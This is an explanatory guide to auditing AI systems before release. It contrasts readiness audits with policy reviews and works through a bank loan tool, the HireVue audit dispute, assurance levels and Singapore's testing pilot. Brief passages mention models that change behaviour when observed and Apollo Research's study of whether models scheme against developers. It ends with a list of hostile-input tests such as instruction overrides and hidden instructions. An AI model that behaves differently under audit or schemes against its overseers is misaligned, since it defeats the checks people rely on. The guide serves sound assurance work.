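# Auditing an AI system before release: testing, scoring and the difference from policy review

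## What a readiness audit is and how it differs from a policy review

In a pre-deployment readiness audit, the auditor tests one AI system and its safeguards shortly before release, against requirements set in advance, and grades the evidence for each result. In a policy review, the reviewer reads an organisation's rules, role descriptions and procedures, and judges whether the necessary ones exist and would be adequate if people followed them. People call both "audits", and the difference matters most to whoever has to act on the result. A bank's board can learn from a favourable policy review how staff are supposed to catch the mistakes of its lending software, but not whether they do catch them.

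"Readiness" is ambiguous too. When vendors sell "AI readiness", they often mean an organisation's fitness to adopt AI at all. GetWidget's *How to Run an AI Readiness Assessment*, a software vendor's guide, sets out a 14-day exercise in which assessors rate a company on its data, infrastructure, skills, governance, choice of uses and handling of change, and then judge whether it can start a pilot. They can do this before any system exists. From here on, "readiness" means a given system's fitness for release. Evidence that a company is fit to adopt AI is only weak evidence that its system is fit for release, since a well-run company with clean data can still build a lending tool that fails.

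### The basic terms

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation", typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. Their definition allows either an organisation's own audit team or outsiders to carry out the audit, though they note that the public and other external parties find internal audits less credible.

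An audit provides assurance, which means grounds for believing a claim about a system, to someone who must rely on the claim and cannot check it personally. Accountants promise only "reasonable" assurance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its standard on controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, states that even effective controls cannot give absolute assurance. It also allows that a control may count as effective despite an occasional lapse.

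A control is a safeguard meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a filter on a chatbot's output, a log, or a person who checks a decision before it goes out. A criterion is a requirement or threshold, fixed before testing, against which the auditor judges a result. It needs to be specific, such as "the system answers 99 requests in 100 within two seconds" rather than "the system should respond quickly." When the evidence falls short of a criterion, the auditor records a finding, which consists of the gap, its cause and its consequence. "Documentation could be stronger" is not a finding, because it leaves out which requirement the documents miss and what harm might follow.

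### The loan example

Suppose a bank is about to release a tool for screening consumer loan applications. At peak, the tool receives 2,000 applications an hour and refers 5% of them to a team of six staff, who each take four minutes per application. The bank's written rule requires a person to check every referred application before the decision takes effect.

The rule describes a fairly demanding control. "Every" means that checking a sample is not enough, and "before" means that the check must happen before the applicant receives a refusal.

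### Reading, interviewing and testing

Assessors can examine, interview and test to gather evidence of whether the bank's control works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists these three methods in its glossary entry *assessment method*. NIST's vocabulary is for checking security controls, but it carries over well to AI systems.

NIST's definition of "examine" covers inspecting, observing and analysing as well as reading. An examination of the bank's rule would begin with reading the documents, which can establish that the rule exists, who approved it, who answers for it and whether another procedure contradicts it. Once the rule is in use, documents can also provide evidence of what staff do. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, gives inspecting records for signs of authorisation as an example of testing a control. But a complete log of sign-offs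 shows only that somebody pressed a button for each application, not whether they read it first.

Interviews fill in some of what the documents leave out. One of the six reviewers might mention that the screen shows the tool's recommendation in large type but puts the applicant's income two clicks away. NIST gives interviews the modest purpose of helping assessors understand, get clarification or find evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, values them much more. In September 2026, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

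That advice about where to look is persuasive, but it does not settle what an auditor may conclude. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor can never determine whether a control is effective solely by asking company personnel. Staff can be mistaken or describe the procedure they were taught instead of the one they follow, and some have an interest in the answer. More interviews do not solve this, because in the PCAOB's view, more of the same evidence cannot make up for its poor quality.

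NIST's *Test* defines a test as exercising something "under specified conditions to compare actual with expected behavior". An auditor could feed the loan tool applications with known faults and see which ones it refers, or put prepared cases into the reviewers' queue and see what the reviewers do with them. Unlike the other two methods, this gives direct evidence of behaviour. But the result holds for the conditions tested, and the auditor has to justify extending it to others. The expected behaviour may also be wrong. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) develops a matrix for identifying the assumptions that justify hiring algorithms. A purely technical test takes such assumptions for granted, so a tool that consistently measures the wrong thing can pass it.

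People and some AI systems also behave differently under examination. The PCAOB warns that an observation is evidence only for the moment it takes place, and that being watched may change how people work. Six reviewers who know that an auditor is timing them will probably not perform as they usually do. Krywko reported that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found in August 2026 that leading AI models adapt their behaviour to who appears to be addressing them, though the effects were small on average. A simple scoring formula for loans would not adapt in this way, but a bank that builds its tool on a language model would have to consider the possibility.

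The PCAOB ranks methods of testing controls by the strength of the evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control independently. In the bank's case, the auditor would take a batch of referred applications, check them without seeing what the staff decided, and compare the results with theirs. The ranking is a rule of thumb, but a readiness audit grades evidence on the same idea.

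### Design and operation

Accountants assess a control's design effectiveness separately from its operating effectiveness. The design is effective if the control would meet its aim when carried out as described by people with the authority and competence to do so. The operation is effective if people did carry out the control and it worked over a period of use. For example, a smoke alarm in the right place with a flat battery is designed effectively but does not operate effectively.

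The distinction also appears in SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which technology suppliers commonly show to customers. In these reports, an accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, an explainer from the accounting firm KLR, a Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of controls as of a specific date, while a Type 2 report covers their design and operating effectiveness over a period. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts that period at 6 to 18 months. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), so readers can see the basis for the opinion. Neither type covers the bank's main worries,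 because none of the five subjects is the fairness of lending decisions.

Before release, the loan tool has no history of real use, so the auditor can't show that the human check operated over any period. Accountants mostly don't face this problem. The PCAOB holds that testing a control over a longer period gives more evidence than testing it over a shorter one, and that a new control must have been in effect for a sufficient time before the auditor can assess it. The readiness auditor has to use a substitute, either a rehearsal in which the six staff work through past applications or a limited pilot with real ones. The auditor can then report that the check worked in a trial of a stated length under stated conditions. This is more evidence than a Type 1 report provides but much less than a Type 2 report does, so stating only that the control "operates effectively" would claim too much.

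When NIST announced *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), a draft guide for assessors, it said that what matters is the extent to which controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. Control assessments, it added, are not about checklists or "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". A control can be implemented correctly and operate as intended without producing the desired outcome. For example, the bank's staff might open every referred application on time but agree with the tool on all of them, including the ones it got wrong.

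### What each examination makes of the bank's rule

A policy reviewer will find the rule on referred applications clear. It covers all the cases it should and places the check at the right moment. If the procedure also names someone responsible for it and provides for absences, the reviewer will probably conclude, correctly, that the control is adequate on paper, but that conclusion is only about the control's design.

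The readiness auditor accepts the policy review's conclusion and then tests how the system handles an actual application. The auditor checks whether the software holds a referred decision until a reviewer signs it off, or sends it out after some interval even if nobody has looked. The auditor also checks whether reviewers can see enough to disagree with the tool, and plants errors to measure how often they catch them. A test under load shows what happens to the review step when the queue fills up at peak. These checks require running the system with its staff, and any of them could turn out badly even if the policy is correct.

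Policy review is useful in its own right. A competent reader can get through the bank's procedures in days, without a test environment, prepared data or any of the six reviewers' time. Policy review is also good at finding gaps, such as a rule that nobody wrote or a task that nobody owns. A test might never reveal that no one has the authority to switch the tool off, because the question arises only when somebody needs to do it.

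A policy review can be conclusive when it finds a gap. PCAOB observes that it generally takes less evidence to show that a control is not working than to show that it is. If the bank had no procedure for referred applications, the reviewer could report a serious gap from reading alone, and there would be little point in running a trial. But reading alone cannot support a favourable verdict. Even GetWidget's scorecard, which rates organisations rather than systems, gives a low governance mark to a company that has a policy document but no working controls.

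Testing also depends on written policy, because a test compares actual behaviour with expected behaviour, and somebody must have written down what to expect. Without the bank's rule, an auditor who saw a few referred applications go out unchecked would have no criterion to judge this against, and the bank could reply that it had only ever meant to check a sample. A careful policy reader can also compare the forecast of applications with the number of staff, provided both figures are in the files. For these reasons, auditors normally begin a readiness audit with a policy review and treat its results as a list of claims to test.

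### The HireVue audit

A well-known dispute over hiring software shows what can happen when an audit relies mainly on documents and interviews. In January 2021 HireVue, whose products large employers use to assess job candidates, announced the results of an outside audit in a press release. The auditor was O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The release quoted the main finding of ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

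The audit covered a product already in use, but it raised the same questions of evidence as a pre-deployment audit. Candidates for early-career jobs recorded answers by webcam and played psychometric games. Algorithms turned the results into scores for eight competencies, including adaptability and dependability. Employers then ranked the candidates by score, invited the highest to an interview, rejected the lowest and passed the rest to a human reviewer.

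ORCAA began by reading HireVue's background documentation. It then interviewed HireVue's own teams, a client, a researcher on AI fairness and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking each how the algorithm could fail and what that would mean for them. It placed their concerns on a grid, agreed with HireVue on which were most pressing, and drew up remedies. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the evaluation did not cover technical details such as the algorithm's code or training data.

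HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected the people involved. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Zuloaga said ORCAA had asked for "multiple, specific analyses of the data and models" and received all of them.

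These accounts are compatible, because an auditor can receive a company's analyses without examining the system they describe. The ORCAA report does contain statistics. For example, it explains that HireVue compares the pass rates of demographic groups and looks for problems when the lowest falls below four-fifths of the highest. But it presents these as HireVue's own tests, and by the accountants' standard, evidence an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence from someone else.

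The interviews and the questions they raised led to a useful finding about a human check, one that a narrow test of the scoring model might have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech for it to score, and an analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. A key driver was very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began to score those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap, according to ORCAA's report. However, ORCAA also wrote that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about the status of the remedies and had not independently validated them, so the evidence that the change worked came only from HireVue.

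ORCAA acknowledged that it had not carried out a comprehensive audit and that the single use it had examined was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, though Zuloaga called it representative. Articles in several technology magazines accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. The company replied that it had published the report and that the press release had specified the scope. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring firm Arthur, told The Markup that the analysis was "very thoughtful" and that the harm came from turning it into marketing. That seems about right, because the report supports a claim about concerns raised and remedies planned, but the quoted sentence, read alone, sounds like a test result.

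Access to the code would not have settled every question. Wilson et al. (2021) audited the candidate-screening product of another company, pymetrics, with its cooperation. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the education company DeepLearning.AI noted that this audit examined the code and found it largely free of social biases, but did not address whether the software picked out the best applicants. In January 2023, HireVue announced that it had hired DCI Consulting Group to audit its algorithms for bias by race, gender and the two combined, following the more specific rules then proposed under New York City's Local Law 144 (HireVue, 2023).

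Outside such special cases, readers still can't assume much from the word "audit". In 2021, The Markup found no standards for what an audit should include, and in September 2026 Krywko found that none yet existed for a rigorous audit of the most powerful AI models. What an auditor examines therefore depends largely on what the two parties agree to in writing before the work starts.

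## Setting the scope, the criteria and the auditor's access

Before testing starts, the auditor and the organisation agree on who will rely on the result, which version of the system the auditor will examine, which parts belong to that system, what counts as a pass and what the auditor may see. Any of these terms can decide the outcome. If the bank hires an auditor to test only its scoring model, the auditor will miss any fault in the queue that carries referred applications to the six reviewers.

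### Who will rely on the result

The bank's release committee wants to know whether to switch the tool on. An investor who buys the bank's loans has less reason to trust the bank, and may want evidence that the bank did not produce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits that mainly inform private decisions from those that make commitments credible between parties with little trust in each other. The paper discusses companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. A single standard would be too weak for some readers or needlessly burdensome for others. If the bank plans to show the same report to the committee and the investor, it should therefore commission the report with the investor in mind.

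The parties also need to agree on the auditor's purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three options. An outside assessor may check the developer's own tests, test the developer's claims by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. If the bank's auditor re-ran the bank's accuracy test, a matching result would show that the bank had reported it correctly, but would not reveal a fault that the test wasn't designed to find. Even a re-run takes preparation, since the assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, which the Forum says are often hard to obtain.

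### The version and the boundary

The system that applicants will face depends on the settings around the model as well as the model's version. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to these settings, such as the model's instructions, filters, data sources and monitoring thresholds, that make earlier audit results outdated. In the loan example, the bank could change how many applications reach the reviewers by moving the cut-off for referrals a few points, without changing the model. The auditor should therefore record all these settings along with the model's version, and check before release that the bank is releasing the system the auditor tested. The agreement should also state which later changes would make the report invalid.

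The boundary of the system is harder to settle. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion by judging the whole system from one part. A system can be unsafe even if its parts are sound. For example, the bank's model might refer the right applications to competent reviewers, while the software between them sends out refusals after a time limit. An auditor can also examine the most visible or best-behaved product and miss a riskier one. If the bank had a second version of the tool in its branches, a good result for the website version would be weak evidence about the branch version.

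Their remedy is to make the whole company the main unit of analysis. That makes sense for a frontier developer, which may have unreleased models that could cause harm if stolen. It would be excessive for a bank deciding whether to release one tool. A more practical boundary for the bank includes everything that can change an applicant's outcome: the model, the software around it, the data it receives and the six reviewers.

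Suppliers' systems often fall partly outside the audit's scope, because the bank cannot grant access to what it does not control. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited that model. Few banks could insist on such an audit. The auditor can still test how a supplier's model behaves inside the loan tool, but cannot test whether the supplier will change it next month. The audit agreement should state the assumption that the model will stay the same, and the bank's contract should require the supplier to give notice of changes.

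### Fixing the criteria first

Suppose the auditor plants 100 errors in the reviewers' queue and the reviewers catch 82. The auditor would record a finding if the bank had set a threshold of 90 beforehand. Without a threshold, a manager under pressure to launch on time could claim afterwards that 80 had always been a sensible target, and nobody could disprove it.

The choice of measure can mislead in the same way. If a poor tool has a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests by luck, it has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least one. A bank that chose which test to report after seeing the results could usually report a pass. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results.

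They also want auditors to be free to define the measures and criteria, instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. The argument is strong where a company could choose measures that make it look good. But the bank bears the risk, so it has a legitimate say in how much to accept, within legal limits. One workable arrangement is for the bank to propose thresholds with reasons, and for the auditor to add others, record any disagreement in the report, or decline the work if the thresholds are too lax for a meaningful audit.

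The parties still need a way to make changes, because a test may turn out to be faulty or the auditor may find a problem that nobody foresaw. The agreement should name one person on each side who can approve a change and must record the date and reason. Nobody should be able to loosen a threshold after seeing the results. Adding a test is less of a problem, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge. But the auditor should report added tests separately, since nobody fixed their criteria in advance.

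### How a narrow scope misleads

An auditor might report only that the bank's scoring model predicts defaults accurately. The bank might then announce that independent auditors had approved its lending tool. Most customers would see only the announcement, which would overstate what the auditor found. HireVue's press release caused a dispute of this kind.

A narrow audit can be cheap and useful to a release committee that knows what other people have checked, but its report can mislead readers who don't. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors tend, often unintentionally, to examine what is easiest to see instead of what is riskiest. They also say that a narrow scope can let a company keep its commitments in form but not in substance.

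Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report describe what the auditor left out and why, for example because of limited resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. Readers need the reason because a refusal might indicate something about the part left out, while a lack of time does not. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference.

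The main limits of an audit belong in the report's conclusion as well as in its list of exclusions, because some people may read only the conclusion. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions, for example, gives the length of the evaluation and the type of access in the same sentence as the result.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An auditor must trust the company on whatever it does not let them check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much the auditor took on trust. In their terms, an auditor with "black-box" access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, one with "grey-box" access can also see some of its internal workings, and one with "white-box" access can see all of them.

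| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | Grey-box access, samples of logs, incident records and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Expected in early to mid-2026 |
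| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very little beyond the soundness of well-studied cryptography and the absence of wholly new ways to cheat | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

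At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but will probably miss a gap between the documents and what staff do. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and talks to staff, which can reveal carelessness and cherry-picked results but not a sophisticated fraud. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 for situations in which the audit's reader assumes the company will cheat if it can, such as checking an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

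They recommend that all frontier developers undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that those with the most advanced systems aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Cost is one reason not to require higher levels of every developer. Their very uncertain estimates are that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. ORCAA's review of HireVue would probably not meet even AAL-1, because at that level the auditor runs tests independently, and the statistics in ORCAA's report came from HireVue.

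An assurance level measures confidence in the audit's conclusions and does not rate the system. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Suppose one developer has an AAL-1 report with no findings and another has an AAL-2 report with three findings. A buyer cannot infer that the second system is worse, since its auditor looked harder, or that it is better because its level is higher. Companies can often fix problems before the auditor publishes, so most published reports may be favourable at every level, and buyers will be tempted to treat the level itself as a rating.

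The bank could not claim one of these levels for its loan tool, because Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy other developers' systems, and a specialised lending tool is not frontier AI anyway. But the bank's committee can ask the auditor the same question: which of the bank's statements did you accept without checking?

### Giving access safely

With deep access, an auditor's laptop could leak a developer's trade secrets or, in the bank's case, the finances of thousands of applicants. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies let auditors work on site or on monitored devices, or divide the material so that only part of the team sees the most sensitive items. They also want a test environment in which the company can't watch or influence the tests, so at the bank, neither the reviewers nor their managers should know which applications the auditor has planted.

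The agreement should set deadlines for granting access and name someone to settle disputes. Otherwise, a company can obstruct an audit without refusing any request, by taking three weeks to answer each one. If the system's release date is fixed, the auditor may then have to drop tests.

### Choices for an internal audit team

An organisation can also audit itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare ways for frontier developers to set up an internal audit team, which examines a company's risk management and reports directly to its board. They based the comparison on professional standards and published cases and did not try out the options, so their ratings of cost and disruption are informed judgements.

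An audit can examine a model, the systems around it or the company's governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay releases and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, can show whether the company would notice and contain misuse, but not how often the model's own safeguards fail. Governance audits examine who makes decisions and who can stop a release. They cost the least and stay current the longest.

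Governance audits can also fail to reflect the actual state of a company's technology. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited. They conclude that combining all three kinds of audit is the most resilient approach but has the highest total cost.

Gomez and colleagues find that in-house auditors know the organisation well and can examine confidential material without sending it outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and seems more independent, but it knows less about how the company works, and the company has to share sensitive material with it or restrict what it can examine. They prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists, though this takes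 more coordination. The arrangement can change as the organisation grows. Monzo, a British bank, moved from fully outsourced internal audit to a mixture and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

More frequent audits give fresher results but put a greater burden on the people who have to answer the auditors' questions. High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit of a model could be out of date for most of the year. They would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems, and add more frequent ones where risks are high or change quickly. For unexpected events, they suggest rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks, which provide only limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously with little disruption to staff, but they are expensive to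 build and someone has to verify that they work.

The last choice is what information auditors can see. Gomez and colleagues rank it from least to most sensitive: organisation charts and policies, descriptions of procedures, interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Without interviews and incident records, auditors can judge how controls are designed but not how they operate. Gomez and colleagues think auditors can't give meaningful assurance about the model itself without technical material, but sharing it carries a risk because stolen weights could enable catastrophic misuse.

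Companies can sometimes give auditors restricted access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, see the written reasoning of two of its models for a limited time and at a limited rate, so that Apollo could study whether the models schemed against their users or developers. Gomez and colleagues say that if even this is too risky, auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

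### What US state laws provide

Illinois is the only state that requires third-party audits of frontier developers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first to do so and notes that the otherwise similar laws in California and New York do not. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A developer is covered if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

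The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and whether it has published the required reports on new models. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. The Act gives auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents, but developers may require auditors to review the materials on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

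This differs considerably from a readiness audit. The audit is annual, so a model may come out months before an auditor looks at how the company handled it. The developer also writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous. An auditor could therefore report full compliance with a weak framework.

California's new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors. It defines these audits as assessments of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law covers AI in general and expressly does not require any developer or user to undergo an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These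 three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend legislation.

### A scope statement for the loan example

The bank and its auditor could put their agreement on half a page.

| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Reader | The bank's release committee. The bank will not quote the result elsewhere without the exclusions below. |
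| Question | Does the tool, together with its human check, meet the criteria below at forecast peak demand? |
| System | Version 1.0 of the tool, including its referral cut-off, incoming data, queue software and review screen, and the six reviewers. The bank will not change any of these during the audit. |
| Exclusions | How outside suppliers produce their data (no access); loan pricing and debt collection (not part of the tool). |
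| Criterion 1 | At 2,000 applications an hour, the software sends out no referred decision before a reviewer has checked it and signed it off. |
| Criterion 2 | The reviewers catch at least 90 of 100 planted errors. |
| Criterion 3 | For each sex and age band in the test data, the approval rate is at least four-fifths of the highest group's. |
| Access | A test copy of the tool, its code and logs, past applications without names, and private interviews with reviewers and engineers. Only the auditor knows which cases are planted. |
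| Taken on trust | The bank's forecast of peak demand. |
| Changes | The bank's head of risk and the lead auditor must both approve changes in writing, with reasons. Neither may loosen a criterion once testing begins. |
| Validity | The conclusions apply to version 1.0 with these settings. |

The first criterion allows no exceptions because the bank's own rule requires a person to check every referred application. The threshold of 90 in the second is a judgement that the committee should be ready to defend, since reviewers who only just met it would still miss one planted error in ten. HireVue used the four-fifths ratio to look for problems in hiring. Here, the auditor would investigate a lower ratio, but a higher one would not prove that the bank lends fairly or lawfully.

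The entry on trust also matters because, if demand turned out to be 3,000 applications an hour, the tool could meet every criterion in the audit and still fail on its first busy day.

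## What to test in the system before release

An auditor can't test everything, so much of the skill lies in choosing which failures would matter most. The areas below apply to most systems, but not equally. For example, a simple scoring formula can't make up facts, and a chatbot with no access to other software has few permissions it could exceed. For every test, the auditor should keep the inputs, the raw outputs, the system's version and settings, and the marking rule, so that someone else can repeat it.

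### Singapore's tests of real applications

Between February and May 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's summariser of medical reports, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, organised the pilot. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model inside it, and run technical tests instead of reviewing procedures.

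The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot shows how people test applications but not how well the applications worked. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them only in beta or with selected users, so the pilot is an imperfect guide to testing before release. But the testers could not use data from live operation, so they were about as short of realistic cases as a pre-release auditor.

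The most common difficulty was finding or generating relevant test data, which participants struggled to do in 13 of the 17 projects. Changi General Hospital, for example, had past patient records, but somebody had to add new annotations before the records were suitable for automated tests. Five projects had trouble with access to the application or its speed, five with confidentiality, four with a lack of visibility into intermediate steps, four with experts' limited time, and three with results that varied from run to run.

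The participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Anyone planning an audit should probably allow more time for preparing test cases than for running them.

A successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025, according to the OECD's policy database entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It still pairs deployers with outside testers. AI Verify Foundation's overview for applicants, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), says participants publish their methods, thresholds and difficulties but keep the results confidential, and should not expect a certificate. By May 2026, the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit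 2026*. The total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. That group included a hiring agent, an accounting application and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

### Performance on the real task

To test whether the system does its job, an auditor runs it on cases with known answers and counts the errors. The hard part is choosing cases that resemble those the system will handle after release. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises testers to list the categories of case in advance and choose some from each, including more of the rare cases if the stakes are high. The auditor should keep this list with the answer key and a note of who wrote the answers.

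A system can score well on average and still make a serious error. According to the pilot's report, a standard measure of summary quality may give every fact equal weight, even though a summary of a colonoscopy report may be worthless if it leaves out the number of polyps. Subject experts therefore need to approve the measure as well as the answers.

It also helps to test the steps between input and output. The hospital's application extracted facts from medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. Softserve, the testing firm, first compared the final output with an expert's answer. It then checked the extracted facts and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should follow. If the output is wrong, these checks show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They can also show when the application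 reached the right answer for the wrong reasons.

### Why a public benchmark score is not enough

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, which people use to compare models. Suppliers often advertise their scores, but these are a poor substitute for a deployer's own tests. The scores usually describe a model on its own and, as Singapore AISI points out, a model that does well on a leaderboard may still fail once a deployer has built it into a larger system.

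Success at one task is also a poor guide to success at another. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1% on them. In the July 2026 results, GPT-5.5 was the best of six leading models and solved only nine. Claude Fable 5, which did well on reasoning and coding leaderboards, solved three. Newer models may do better, but a buyer who had seen only the leaderboards would not have expected these results.

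Models may also have seen a benchmark's published questions during training, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. The deployer's own test cases avoid this problem as long as they stay private.

Benchmarks are still useful for choosing between models early on, and for risks that are similar across applications. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines, recommends public benchmarks for harmful content. It recommends none for biased decisions, because what counts as fair depends on the decision, and none for data leaks, because leaks depend on what data the application can reach.

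### Differences between groups of people

IMDA describes two kinds of test for whether a system treats groups differently without good reason. In a parity test, the auditor compares outcomes across groups, such as the approval rates of men and women. In a perturbation test, the auditor changes only one characteristic of a case and checks whether the decision changes.

Tests that change one attribute, such as sex, and parity tests, which compare overall rates between groups, can each miss what the other finds. If a lending tool isn't given an applicant's sex but marks down part-time workers, changing the sex on the form will make no difference, even if the tool refuses far more women than men. A parity test would reveal the gap, but not whether there was a legitimate reason for it. Conversely, a tool could be biased against women in some cases and against men in others, and the two biases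 could cancel out in the overall rates.

The auditor should also check combinations of characteristics, as the tester of the pilot's candidate-screening tool did for sex and race. Suppose a tool receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 40 older women, 60 older men, 60 younger women and 40 younger men. It approves 50% of women, men, older applicants and younger applicants, but older women's approval rate is two-thirds of older men's.

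Auditors should keep a record of the number of people and decisions behind every rate, because a ratio of 0.8 might come from thousands of applications or from nine.

### Data quality and origin

The auditor needs to know whether the data describe the people the system will serve, and whether the organisation was entitled to use them. The auditor can test some of this easily by tracing a sample of records to their source, counting missing and impossible values, and comparing the data with recent cases. The auditor should also check that the test cases did not appear in the training data, and that no field contains information that becomes available only after the decision. For example, a record of collections activity would make a model look excellent at predicting default, but no new applicant would have one.

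Running the system can't show where its data came from, so the auditor also needs to interview the people who prepared the data and get an inventory that lists each source, its date, the permission to use it and any later changes. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) combines interviews with an analysis of data, models and experimental results, because it regards process and outcomes as complementary but incomplete signals of quality. The paper tests the method on only two systems, a company's document tagger and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, so the evidence that it works is still early.

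The records are often accurate but measure the wrong thing. A hiring tool trained on managers' past decisions will predict whom the managers liked, which may not be who did the job well.

### Security against hostile input

Anyone who can give the system text, files or data may try to make it break its rules. The main categories to test are:

- direct attempts by a user to override the system's instructions
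- instructions hidden in documents or web pages that the system reads
- attempts to extract confidential data
- false or corrupted data meant to change a decision
- attempts to make the system unavailable.

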